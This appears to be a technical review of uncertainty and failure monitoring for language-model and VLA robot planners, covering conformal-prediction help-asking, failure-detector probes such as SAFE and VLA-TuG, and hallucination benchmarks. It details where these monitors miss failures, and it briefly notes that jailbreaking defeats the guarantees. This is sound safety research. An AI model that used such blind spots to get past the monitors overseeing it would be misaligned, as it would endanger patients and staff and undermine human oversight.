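Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration cases and accepts an error rate of 0.1. Then $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the threshold is $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$. The nurse says "put the chair away", and the planner's confidence is 0.45 for the storeroom, 0.35 for the day room, 0.15 for the lift lobby and 0.05 for somewhere else. The storeroom and the day room pass the threshold, so the robot asks which of them she means. If the planner had given the storeroom 0.80, the other options would have shared the remaining 0.20, so only the storeroom would have passed and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

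Conformal prediction gives even a bad model a valid threshold, but that threshold is useless. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the untrained Gemma 3 model assigned so little confidence to the correct action that every prediction set contained all six actions. The robot therefore met its 95% target by asking for help at every step. A planner that uses conformal prediction should be judged mainly on how rarely it has to ask.

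Since $k$ cannot exceed $N$, the method needs at least $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$ cases, which is 9 for a 90% target, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer cases, the robot has to keep every option. Even at 99.9%, a robot that takes 200 instructions a day would make about one mistake every five days.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 19 cases, about one set in twelve would give a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and calibrate to a slightly stricter error rate, so the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

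### Tests on robots

KnowNo, built by Ren and colleagues, was by their account the first system to apply conformal prediction to language-based planning. It gives the planner a text description of the scene, which in most tests comes from an object detector. The model writes four options, then a program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them. When the robot asks for help, a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option isn't there. Labelling 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

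The method has to change for tasks with several steps. Five steps that are each right 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time if their errors are independent. The steps of one task are also not exchangeable, because what the robot does first affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the step where the planner had the least confidence in the correct action. If its confidence in the correct actions was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the task scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The robot applies the threshold computed from these scores at every step, and the guarantee covers the entire task.

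In simulation, with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 18% of trials when people used unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when they were vague about position. In physical tests, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated tastes in 50 trials, and a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
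|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The planning results were very close to the targets, but the robot in the kitchen completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses, and the kitchen robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying its 87% planning success rate by 86% gives 75%, so failed movements account for nearly all of the shortfall.

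The robot also needed a lot of help. With the rule that added up raw probabilities, it asked even more often for the same rate of correct plans, at 72% of the food-sorting steps and in 81% of the kitchen trials. But a robot that asks a question in nine out of ten trials can't work unsupervised.

### Asking less often

Several later systems try to make the planner's confidence more informative before setting the threshold. *LBAP* (2024) combines this confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model reason about its own uncertainty first, and reports fewer needless questions. *CovNav* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction to determine when a navigating robot is unsure enough to switch from a quick answer to slower reasoning.

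Wang and colleagues change the model's training. Their method, CoFineLLM, adds a penalty to the usual objective of making correct actions more probable. For each training question the penalty is

$$\mathbf{1}(p_y \ge \delta)\,\max(p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\, 0),$$

where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct action, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest confidence in any wrong one, and $\delta = 1-q$ is the threshold. The penalty applies only when both actions pass the threshold, which is when the robot would ask a question although the right answer was already in the set. The threshold shifts as the model learns, so the program recomputes it at intervals.

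With a 95% target, ordinary training cut the share of steps on which the planner asked a question from 100% to 12.7%, and the penalty cut it further to 9.7%. The share of missions finished without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task. With an 85% target, the penalty made a proportionally larger difference, reducing questions from 3.7% of steps to 1.0%. The environment was easy for a planner, with six possible actions, a six-by-six grid and a text description of where everything was.

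### Asking about movements as well as plans

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between plan and movement that showed up in the kitchen. The robot samples ten possible movements from its control model and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the right hole", and a second one chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above". Conformal prediction then narrows these options to a set. The robot acts if the set contains one movement and asks a question if it contains several options. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take over and demonstrate the movement, and later trains on the demonstration.

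The model that chooses can be badly overconfident. Suppose a person says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side" and all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole. The model will tend to pick the right-hand hole and ignore the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the person's possible intentions $\theta$ first, estimate how likely each one is, and rate the options separately for each intention:

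$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

If the model assigns a 20% probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" now gets about 20%, which may be enough to keep it in the set. Asking the model to reason step by step worked less well, and in some tests the robot then asked for clarification almost every time.

With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the new scoring met the target in simulation and on two tasks with a physical arm. Each test used only 40 cases, too few to reliably tell a true rate of 85% from one of 75%. On a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the system predicts that a block will slide into a hole when it would actually jam, the robot can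 confidently make a mistake that doesn't count toward its allowed error rate.

The control model in these tests was not a VLA, though Yuan and colleagues say their method would work with one. Failure detectors for VLAs use related thresholds that vary during a movement.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The corridor robot would be guaranteed to choose the right plan in at least 90% of jobs, on average, if the jobs are like those in the calibration data and people answer its questions correctly, but either condition can fail.

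A robot can be right 90% of the time on average and still be wrong in every case of a particular kind. If 90 jobs in 100 involve chairs and the robot gets them all right, it can mishandle the oxygen cylinder in the other ten and still meet the target. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot will ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen test, a person asked KnowNo to put the soda in the drawer when there were two drawers. Because of the model's bias, the set contained only the top drawer, so the robot would have gone ahead without asking. The person did mean the top drawer, but if they had meant the other one, the robot would have chosen wrongly without warning and the guarantee would still have held.

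When engineers know which objects are dangerous, the best remedy is probably to calibrate separately for them, but a 99.9% target for oxygen cylinders needs 999 calibration cases with oxygen cylinders. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) instead trains a small network to adjust the score to the scene, so that the robot can be more careful in risky situations and less careful in harmless ones. However, an overall guarantee is still an average across situations.

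The loss of exchangeability is more serious for robots in open environments. A threshold calibrated in one ward has no guaranteed error rate in another, where the planner may be confidently wrong more often. Kim and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the checks on a robot's decisions that get significantly worse under distribution shift. Even in one place, cases may stop resembling the calibration data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls exchangeability less plausible for sequential decisions. KnowNo's whole-task scoring addresses this within a single task but not across months of use. Jailbreaking also breaks exchangeability, because an attacker deliberately picks the instruction most likely to fool the planner.

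The threshold may still work in a new environment. Wang and colleagues took a threshold from their original grid and used it in a smaller one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 missions, the planner was right in 98.1%, above the 95% target. This is encouraging, but the four types of mission stayed the same, and the theory did not predict the result.

Another option is to allow for a shift of limited size. Let $d$ be the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new settings. The success rate in the new setting is then at least $1 - \epsilon - d$, so engineers who expect $d$ to be at most 0.05 can calibrate to 95% success and still get at least 90% if they are right. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a robust form of conformal prediction for planning in changed environments. In an open environment, however, nobody can measure $d$ in advance.

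Recalibrating in the new environment is the safest option, and for simple tasks it takes only an hour and a half of labelling. Recalibration is also needed when the model changes. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of retraining, and a hospital would have to do so whenever the supplier replaced the robot's planner.

The correct option may also be missing from the list. KnowNo's fifth option, "not listed", brings this case within the guarantee, provided that the calibration data contains such cases and the planner's confidence in that option passes the threshold when no other option is correct. The fifth option does not help if the description of the scene is wrong. If the detector misses a metal bowl, the description includes only the plastic one, and the planner has no basis for asking before it uses the microwave. Ren and colleagues name this dependence on an accurate description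 as a main limitation. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) replaces the single confidence figure with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflicts of meaning. These signals could help a robot choose between asking a question and looking again, but they do not themselves provide a guarantee.

Finally, KnowNo's proof and experiments both assume that the person always answers correctly, but people make mistakes. If $h$ is the share of jobs in which the robot asks and gets a wrong answer, the guaranteed success rate falls to $1 - \epsilon - h$. In the kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of trials, so a person who answered one question in ten wrongly would reduce an 85% guarantee to about 78%. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration. A hospital could also measure $h$ with its own nurses and set a stricter target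 for the planner. Asking fewer questions would reduce $h$, so there is a safety reason to use methods such as CoFineLLM as well as a practical one. But Kim and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are not enough when people and robots adapt to each other over time. The measured $h$ could become too low, for example, if nurses who answered carefully in the first week were choosing the first option without reading it by the tenth.

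## Experiments on detecting failure during a task

A planner that uses conformal prediction can ask a question because it writes out several options and gives each a probability. A VLA outputs only movements, so it appears certain as long as the arm keeps going. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) shows two VLAs that miss an object in simulation and then make the placing movement anyway. A person watching would notice, but nothing in the VLA's output marks the mistake. Engineers therefore add a failure detector, a monitor that predicts during a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) whether the attempt will fail.

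Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST (an older relative of π0.7), build each movement from a series of tokens and assign a probability to each one. Gu and colleagues tried four ways of turning these probabilities into a risk score and judged each by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. ROC-AUC is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. On tasks held back from training, these scores got between 54% and 62%.

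Sampling ten possible movements at each step and measuring how much they differed worked better, at about 71%. But generating ten samples took π0 about 1.5 times as long as generating one, and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long, which is a serious drawback for a robot that is already moving.

### Reading the hidden state

Gu and colleagues' detector, SAFE, instead uses the VLA's hidden state, the long list of numbers into which the network condenses the images and the instruction before its last stage computes a movement. When Gu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks, those from failing rollouts fell in the same region regardless of the task. In one rollout, the states moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

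A probe, which is a small network of one or two layers, reads the hidden state $e_t$ at each step and outputs a risk score $s_t$. The VLA itself stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. One version of the probe rates each step separately and adds up the ratings:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. This score can only rise. The other version keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. Both add less than a millisecond per step.

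To train the probe, Gu and colleagues need only rollouts labeled as successes or failures. The labels record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it acted safely. A robot that knocks over a drip stand while delivering the chair to the storeroom counts as a success, and so does a jailbroken robot that blocks the fire exit as instructed.

Across four combinations of VLA and simulator, the two versions of the probe averaged 78% and 77% on unseen tasks. The best alternative, which compares each hidden state with stored ones from earlier failures and successes, averaged 74%. On familiar tasks the gap was about one point. For π0, however, disagreement among ten sampled gripper commands predicted failure slightly better than the probe on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues also collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts on each of 13 tasks with a physical Franka arm, a common laboratory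 robot. The version of the probe that adds up its ratings again did best.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A fixed threshold works poorly for a score that rises during a rollout, because a threshold low enough to catch an early mistake will also be crossed by normal rollouts by the end. SAFE uses functional conformal prediction, which extends conformal prediction from single scores to whole curves.

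Engineers first compute the average score $\mu_t$ of successful rollouts at each step. They then take other successful rollouts as calibration data and record the most that each one ever rises above the average:

$$S_j = \max_t \left(s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t\right).$$

Each curve is now a single number, so the engineers can sort these numbers and choose a cut-off $q$ exactly as they would for a planner. The alarm threshold at step $t$ is

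$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q.$$

This is the simplest form of the method, and other forms let the margin vary over time too. With 19 calibration rollouts and a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 18th smallest excess. If $q$ is 0.15 and successful rollouts average 0.10 at step 20 and 0.40 at step 100, the alarm goes off above 0.25 at step 20 and above 0.55 at step 100.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as the calibration data, its score stays below the threshold at every step with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it for any $\alpha$. Limiting missed failures matters more for a safety claim, because a missed failure may injure a patient, while a false alarm takes up some of the hospital's time.

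### Distribution shift and missed alarms

Even the limit on false alarms depends on the new rollouts resembling the old ones. A cluttered table or a reworded instruction changes the VLA's hidden states and therefore the risk scores. If the scores fall, a failing rollout can stay below the threshold until it is over, and if they rise, successful rollouts set off the alarm.

A VLA often succeeds in unfamiliar surroundings, so a robot that stopped whenever its surroundings looked unfamiliar would often stop unnecessarily. *VLA-Scope* (2026) therefore treats novelty and failure separately. Its first stage recognises unfamiliar starting conditions with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, and its second predicts failure from the robot's movements and the VLA's hidden states. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a measure of how unusual the VLA's hidden states are with a check on whether successive movement plans agree where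 they overlap, and it needs no failed rollouts for training. The detector in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.87 over twelve sets of altered simulated tasks, but scored only 0.64 on one set with changed positions.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's probe but change its data. They slightly alter tasks that the VLA already attempts. In simulation, they add irrelevant objects or have a language model rephrase the instruction, so that "pick up" becomes "lift" or "grab". On the physical robot, they also use cluttered backgrounds, new objects, negated instructions, and changes to scene and wording together. The frozen VLA then attempts each altered task, and they label the result. When they collect training data in simulation, they use a program to discard any rollout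 whose gripper path nearly matches one already in the set.

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested adding these extra rollouts to the probe's training data, to the calibration data, and to both. In simulation, they trained the probes on ordinary tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks, and on a few altered ones. They then evaluated the probes on 2,406 rollouts per VLA from a harder collection with many kinds of change. In the physical experiments, they tested a Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. The untuned π0 never succeeded in preliminary trials on this arm, so they first fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations.

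The table gives averages over nine values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9. The first number in each cell is the F1 score and the second is the reported ROC-AUC.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.73 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 |
| SAFE | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
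| Altered rollouts in training only | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.67 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every column, but the top row changes what the F1 scores mean. F1 combines correct alarms ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and missed failures ($FN$):

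$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

A rule that always predicts failure catches every failure. If a share $p$ of the rollouts fail, its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, so it scores well when failures are common. The physical π0 failed in about 58% of its test rollouts, which gives the rule an F1 of 0.73. SAFECAST raised F1 on this robot from 0.41 to 0.54, but its F1 stayed below 0.73 at every value of $\alpha$ the team tried.

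The comparison shows that most of the physical π0's failures went undetected at any reasonable setting. At $\alpha = 0.1$, F1 was 0.17 for SAFE and 0.30 for SAFECAST. If at least half of SAFECAST's alarms were correct, it caught about a fifth of the failures. The comparison doesn't make SAFECAST worse than useless, because nobody would deploy a detector that stops every attempt.

Scarce data is probably one reason. Without the altered rollouts, the physical π0 had only 14 successful rollouts for calibration. By the usual formula, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.1$ then depends only on the most extreme one. The results for π0-FAST are better. SAFECAST averaged 0.81, above the trivial rule's 0.77, though it reached only 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The clearest gain over the trivial rule is for π0 in simulation, where failures were less common.

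To calculate ROC-AUC, Rajaprakash and colleagues compute the true-alarm and false-alarm rates at each $\alpha$ and measure the area under the resulting stretch of curve. A rule that treats every rollout alike, such as always predicting failure, produces a single point and so gets 0 instead of the usual 0.5. SAFE's 0.26 on the physical π0 therefore does not mean that it ranks rollouts worse than chance. The values are also hard to compare with each other, because a detector can gain area by covering a wider range of false-alarm rates. The largest improvement, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

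A probe trained in simulation can be of some use on a physical robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe entirely on simulated rollouts and used physical ones only to set its threshold. It reached an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a probe that had only the smaller set of physical rollouts. Simulated rollouts are much easier to collect, but both probes scored below the trivial rule.

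When the team added different lighting, tabletop colours and sentence structures to the training data, the detectors usually did worse than those trained on extra objects and simple rewording. In a separate test, the team told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. Its success rate fell from above 90% to around 50%, so about half the time it put the bowl on the plate anyway.

SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee, because the altered rollouts are a guess about what the robot will encounter. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still degrade outside them. For example, a hospital could add trolleys and drip stands to the calibration scenes and still not cover the case of the child in the cardboard box.

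### Late alarms and false alarms

The ROC-AUC scores for SAFE use the highest risk score in the entire rollout, so an alarm counts even if it comes after the failure. In the failed physical rollouts that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came after the VLA had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. They also compared average alarm times with when people judged that a rollout had failed, and concluded that SAFE could potentially warn of failures in advance.

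*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested early detection more strictly. An alarm counted as early only if it came no later than the failure, defined as the first obvious mistake or the point at which a person would take over. A vision-language model marked these moments on video, so the reference times may contain errors. The team measured early detection over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. On this scale, a detector scores 20% if its early alarms in failed rollouts are as common as its false alarms in successful ones.

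With π0.5 in simulation, the version of SAFE with a memory scored 75.5% on familiar tasks but 34.9% on unseen ones. On a physical robot, it scored 44.5% on familiar tasks and 25.1% on unseen ones. The 25.1% is close to 20%, so SAFE gave almost no useful early warning on the unseen physical tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that SAFE's training was part of the problem. SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as failing, including the steps after the mistake, so its probe may learn what a failed attempt looks like rather than what precedes a failure. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the steps before the failure. It raised early detection to 47.9% on the unseen simulated tasks with π0.5. When an entire skill, such as stacking, was missing from the training data, it scored 39.0% against SAFE's 30.1%. But it did no better than SAFE on two of the six sets of unseen tasks,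 and on the physical robot it reached only 25.8%.

VLA-TuG's threshold also covers missed failures. The team tries many candidate thresholds $h$ on calibration rollouts and keeps only those for which a statistical test supports both of these claims:

$$\text{FPR}(h) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) \ge \beta,$$

where FPR is the share of successful rollouts with a false alarm and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures with an early one. Both claims hold together with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, and the engineers know before deployment that the detector can't meet their targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets.

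In the remaining experiments, VLA-TuG met both targets every time on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of experiments and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. A simpler conformal threshold, which uses only each rollout's highest score, met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments on unseen tasks. This comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG, because the simpler method had to return a threshold even in the experiments where VLA-TuG returned none.

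With limits on both kinds of error, engineers can work out how often an alarm is right. Suppose the hospital robot does 200 jobs a day and fails at 5% of them. A detector that catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successes will raise 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only 30% of its alarms are real. In general,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

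where $\pi$ is the share of jobs that fail. If half the jobs failed, as in the physical data that Gu and colleagues collected, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Test results from a set with many failures can therefore make a detector look far more trustworthy than it would be on a ward.

### Changing the instruction

Some failures come from wording that the VLA handles badly, and software can try to prevent them. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a physical test in which a Franka arm running π0.5 had to put a green cube in a blue basket and a red cube in an orange one. The arm succeeded in 56.7% of attempts, but in 6.7% when the instruction instead asked it to put the cubes away "in similar color baskets".

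Jeong and colleagues place a second model between the person and the VLA. This model uses camera images to give the VLA a new instruction for each stage of the task, such as picking up the green cube. To train it, they have a vision-language model describe videos of the robot at work. Another language model then produces 16 variations on each sequence of descriptions. The team runs the variations on the robot, keeps those that raise the success rate, and trains the second model to produce similar ones. The VLA doesn't change.

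New wording can also make the robot worse. An additional small network $\psi$ therefore predicts from the first camera image and the original instruction how much rewording will help. Jeong and colleagues define harm as a lower success rate, not as injury or damage. They collect calibration cases in which rewording was harmful, and use conformal prediction to choose a threshold $q$ such that

$$P(\psi(X) \ge q \mid \text{rewording is harmful}) \le \alpha.$$

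Below the threshold, the VLA receives the person's original words. The guarantee is that the system rewords in at most a share $\alpha$ of the situations where rewording would lower the success rate, but this does not limit how often the robot fails.

Most of the gain in simulation came from keeping the original instruction whenever $\psi$ predicted that rewording would do harm. Over 10,000 simulated rollouts, π0.5 succeeded about 70.0% of the time with the original instructions and 70.9% when the second model always reworded them. Using $\psi$ without calibration to choose when to reword raised success to 75.0%, and the calibrated threshold raised it to 76.0%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the share of cases the system reworded, among those where rewording would do harm, fell from 38.9% to 9.3%. On the physical arm, this share fell from 61.1% to 2.2%.

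| Physical task, 30 attempts per cell | Original instruction | Rewording, uncalibrated | Rewording, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two cubes, usual wording | 56.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Sort two cubes, changed wording | 6.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Bowl on microwave, usual wording | 73.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Bowl on microwave, changed wording | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% |

The second model can also respond to events during a task. When a person took the green cube back out of its basket, π0.5 alone put the cube in the wrong basket, but with an updated instruction π0.5 returned it to the correct one. With the second model, however, the robot could update its movements only 3.6 times a second instead of 14.7.

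The guarantee covers the kinds of change in the calibration data, for which Jeong and colleagues collected 20 cases per combination of scene and wording. The decision whether to reword is also made only once, at the start. Rewording cannot give the robot a skill it lacks, so it complements a failure detector but doesn't replace one.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

Gu and colleagues assume that after an alarm the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. Podolinsky and colleagues propose matching the response to the type of failure, for example by stopping, retrying or handing over to a person. VLA-TuG assigns each predicted failure to one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen simulated tasks, its top prediction was up to 79% more accurate than always choosing the most common type, but on the unseen physical task it was only 8% more accurate.

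In one demonstration, a robot was about to miss a toy mushroom and hit the table. VLA-TuG raised an alarm, and the system paused the VLA and moved the gripper towards the mushroom. The VLA then resumed and grasped it. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and did not measure how often such corrections work.

They also did not test whether stopping is safe, and neither did Gu and colleagues or Rajaprakash and colleagues. Stopping will often be unsafe. If the corridor robot stops while an oxygen cylinder is half off its stand, the cylinder may fall, and opening the gripper would make a fall more likely. A stopped robot can also block an exit. The right response depends on what the robot is holding and where it is, and a risk score doesn't include this information.

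It also depends on how often alarms are right. If $p$ is the chance that an alarm is correct and stopping always prevents the failure, stopping reduces the expected harm only when

$$p \times \text{harm of the failure} > \text{harm of stopping}.$$

With the 30% from the hospital example, the failure must be more than about three times as harmful as the stop. Dropping a cylinder easily meets that condition if the robot can stop with the cylinder still upright, but misplacing a chair doesn't if stopping would leave the robot in the path of a patient's bed.

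The time available limits the choice further. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes at the same step as the failure, and a step in their main simulated tests lasts 0.4 seconds. A controller could slow the arm in that time, but a nurse at the other end of the ward could not take over. With 19 false alarms a day, the nurse might also stop responding to them.

For an assurance case, the hospital would need to test the detector and the robot's response together. It could trigger alarms at random moments during ordinary jobs, including while the robot is carrying something, and record what happens when the robot stops, puts the object down or waits for a nurse. Tests should continue after the VLA resumes, because a pause can leave the arm in a position that never occurred in the calibration rollouts, and the false-alarm limit then no longer applies.

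## Simulation tests of hallucination and missed hazards

A failure detector can warn that an attempt is going wrong, but its risk score doesn't identify the cause. The robot may have a fact wrong, such as reaching for a trolley that isn't there, or it may have every fact right and still be about to hurt somebody. Simulation helps testers tell these cases apart because the simulator holds a complete record of every object. Testers can also leave a knife near a simulated child without putting anyone at risk.

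### Three kinds of robot hallucination

The corridor robot could hallucinate in three ways:

- An absent object: a storeroom on a ward that has none.
- An action the object does not allow: it plans to switch on the linen trolley, or to grasp a chair that is out of reach.
- A step believed done: its gripper closes on air, and it drives off to put down a chair that it never picked up.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of language-model agents in general, divides hallucinations into five types and nine subtypes. The shorter list is enough for robots because each kind on it needs a different check.

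*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) uses separate labels for planners that use nonexistent objects and planners that try an action too early, such as picking something up before driving within reach. An object remembered from an outdated map does not count as hallucinated. The planner has used its information correctly, so the robot needs a newer map rather than a better planner.

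*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a VLA's action $a$ in a physical state $s$ as a hallucination if $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)=0$, meaning the movement is physically invalid. One cause it identifies is that many VLAs turn random numbers smoothly into movements. If half the demonstrators steered the arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, numbers between those that produce the left path and those that produce the right path can produce a path through the vase. The hallucination rate can rise roughly in proportion to the number of distinct ways of doing the task.

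Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, measured the first two kinds in language-model planners. Each planner received an instruction and a text list of the objects in a simulated home, with the states each object could take, and had to write the goal in temporal logic. Any object in the goal that was missing from the list, or any state the list did not allow, counted as a hallucination. Across 2,574 prompts and 12 models, the team provoked errors by adding an absent object to the instruction, removing a needed object from the scene, renaming objects, or replacing the scene with an unrelated one.

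The table gives the share of mentioned objects that were absent, for five of the models in the harder of two simulators.

| Planner | Original prompt | Absent object added to instruction | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
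| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Larger models mostly ignored objects that were mentioned in the instruction but absent from the scene, but they did much worse when the task was impossible and the right answer was to give no plan. Disallowed states were rarer, at 15.0% or less for every model in this simulator, but the team had not tried to provoke them.

Some of these errors would be harmless. One instruction told the robot to shelve some books without bumping into the printer. The scene had no printer, so writing "do not touch the printer" in the plan counted as a hallucination. Calling a pail a "bucket" also counted as one.

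### Weighting steps by what the robot can do

An early remedy for impossible actions was SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". As Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots* explains, a language model scores how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a second model scores whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. SayCan multiplies the two:

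$$\text{score}(a) = P(a \text{ is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(a \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{current state}).$$

Suppose someone asks for a sponge that the robot can't yet see. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The chance of success is 0.1 for picking it up and 0.9 for finding it. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge. These numbers are invented, but the project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes the same choice.

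On 101 tasks with a physical robot, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed 74% of the tasks. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give results for the first release, which planned correctly 70% of the time and completed 61% of the tasks. On the 15 longest tasks, it planned correctly 47% of the time and completed 33%. According to the slides, performance nearly halved without the second model's scores.

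SayCan gives a lower score to a step that the robot is likely to fail at, but it doesn't measure harm. For example, putting a chair in front of a fire exit has a high chance of success because it is easy. SayCan is also hard to use in an open environment because somebody has to build and score each skill on its fixed list in advance.

### Restricting plans to the scene map

Plans that name absent objects have a more direct remedy. The robot's perception software gives the planner a list of the objects it has found, and a program checks every object name in the plan against that list. If a name isn't on the list, the program rejects the plan or sends it back with the name marked.

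Giving the planner the list helps on its own. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) found that plans made with scene information were easier to execute and left the simulated home closer to the intended state than plans made without it. But the list isn't enough, because every planner that Chakraborty and colleagues tested had one and still made errors.

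They also tried sending plans back to the model for correction. When the scene was unrelated to the task, Llama 3 8B mentioned 66.5% of the missing objects. General guidance to correct itself reduced this to 59.1%, while feedback that named the invented objects reduced it to 25.4%. When the only problem was that the instruction mentioned an absent object, naming that object reduced the figure from 60.5% to zero. The model was apparently far better at dropping an irrelevant object than at giving up on an impossible task.

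A program that rejects every unlisted name would keep absent objects out of the plan. It would also reject "bucket" when the map lists a "pail", so it needs a list of synonyms. A bigger problem is that the planner may replace the missing object with another object in the scene, and the resulting plan would pass the name check. When the scene had no washing machine, one of the stronger models turned on the shower instead. Another planner reported that there was no cat to pick up and planned to pick up some clothes.

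Errors in the map can also make the check wrong. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), people supplied the initial map by hand or a language model produced it at the start of each experiment, and the language model then updates the map as the robot works. If the same model writes both the map and the plan, it can invent a storeroom that appears in both, and the check will pass it.

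### Checking the plan before execution

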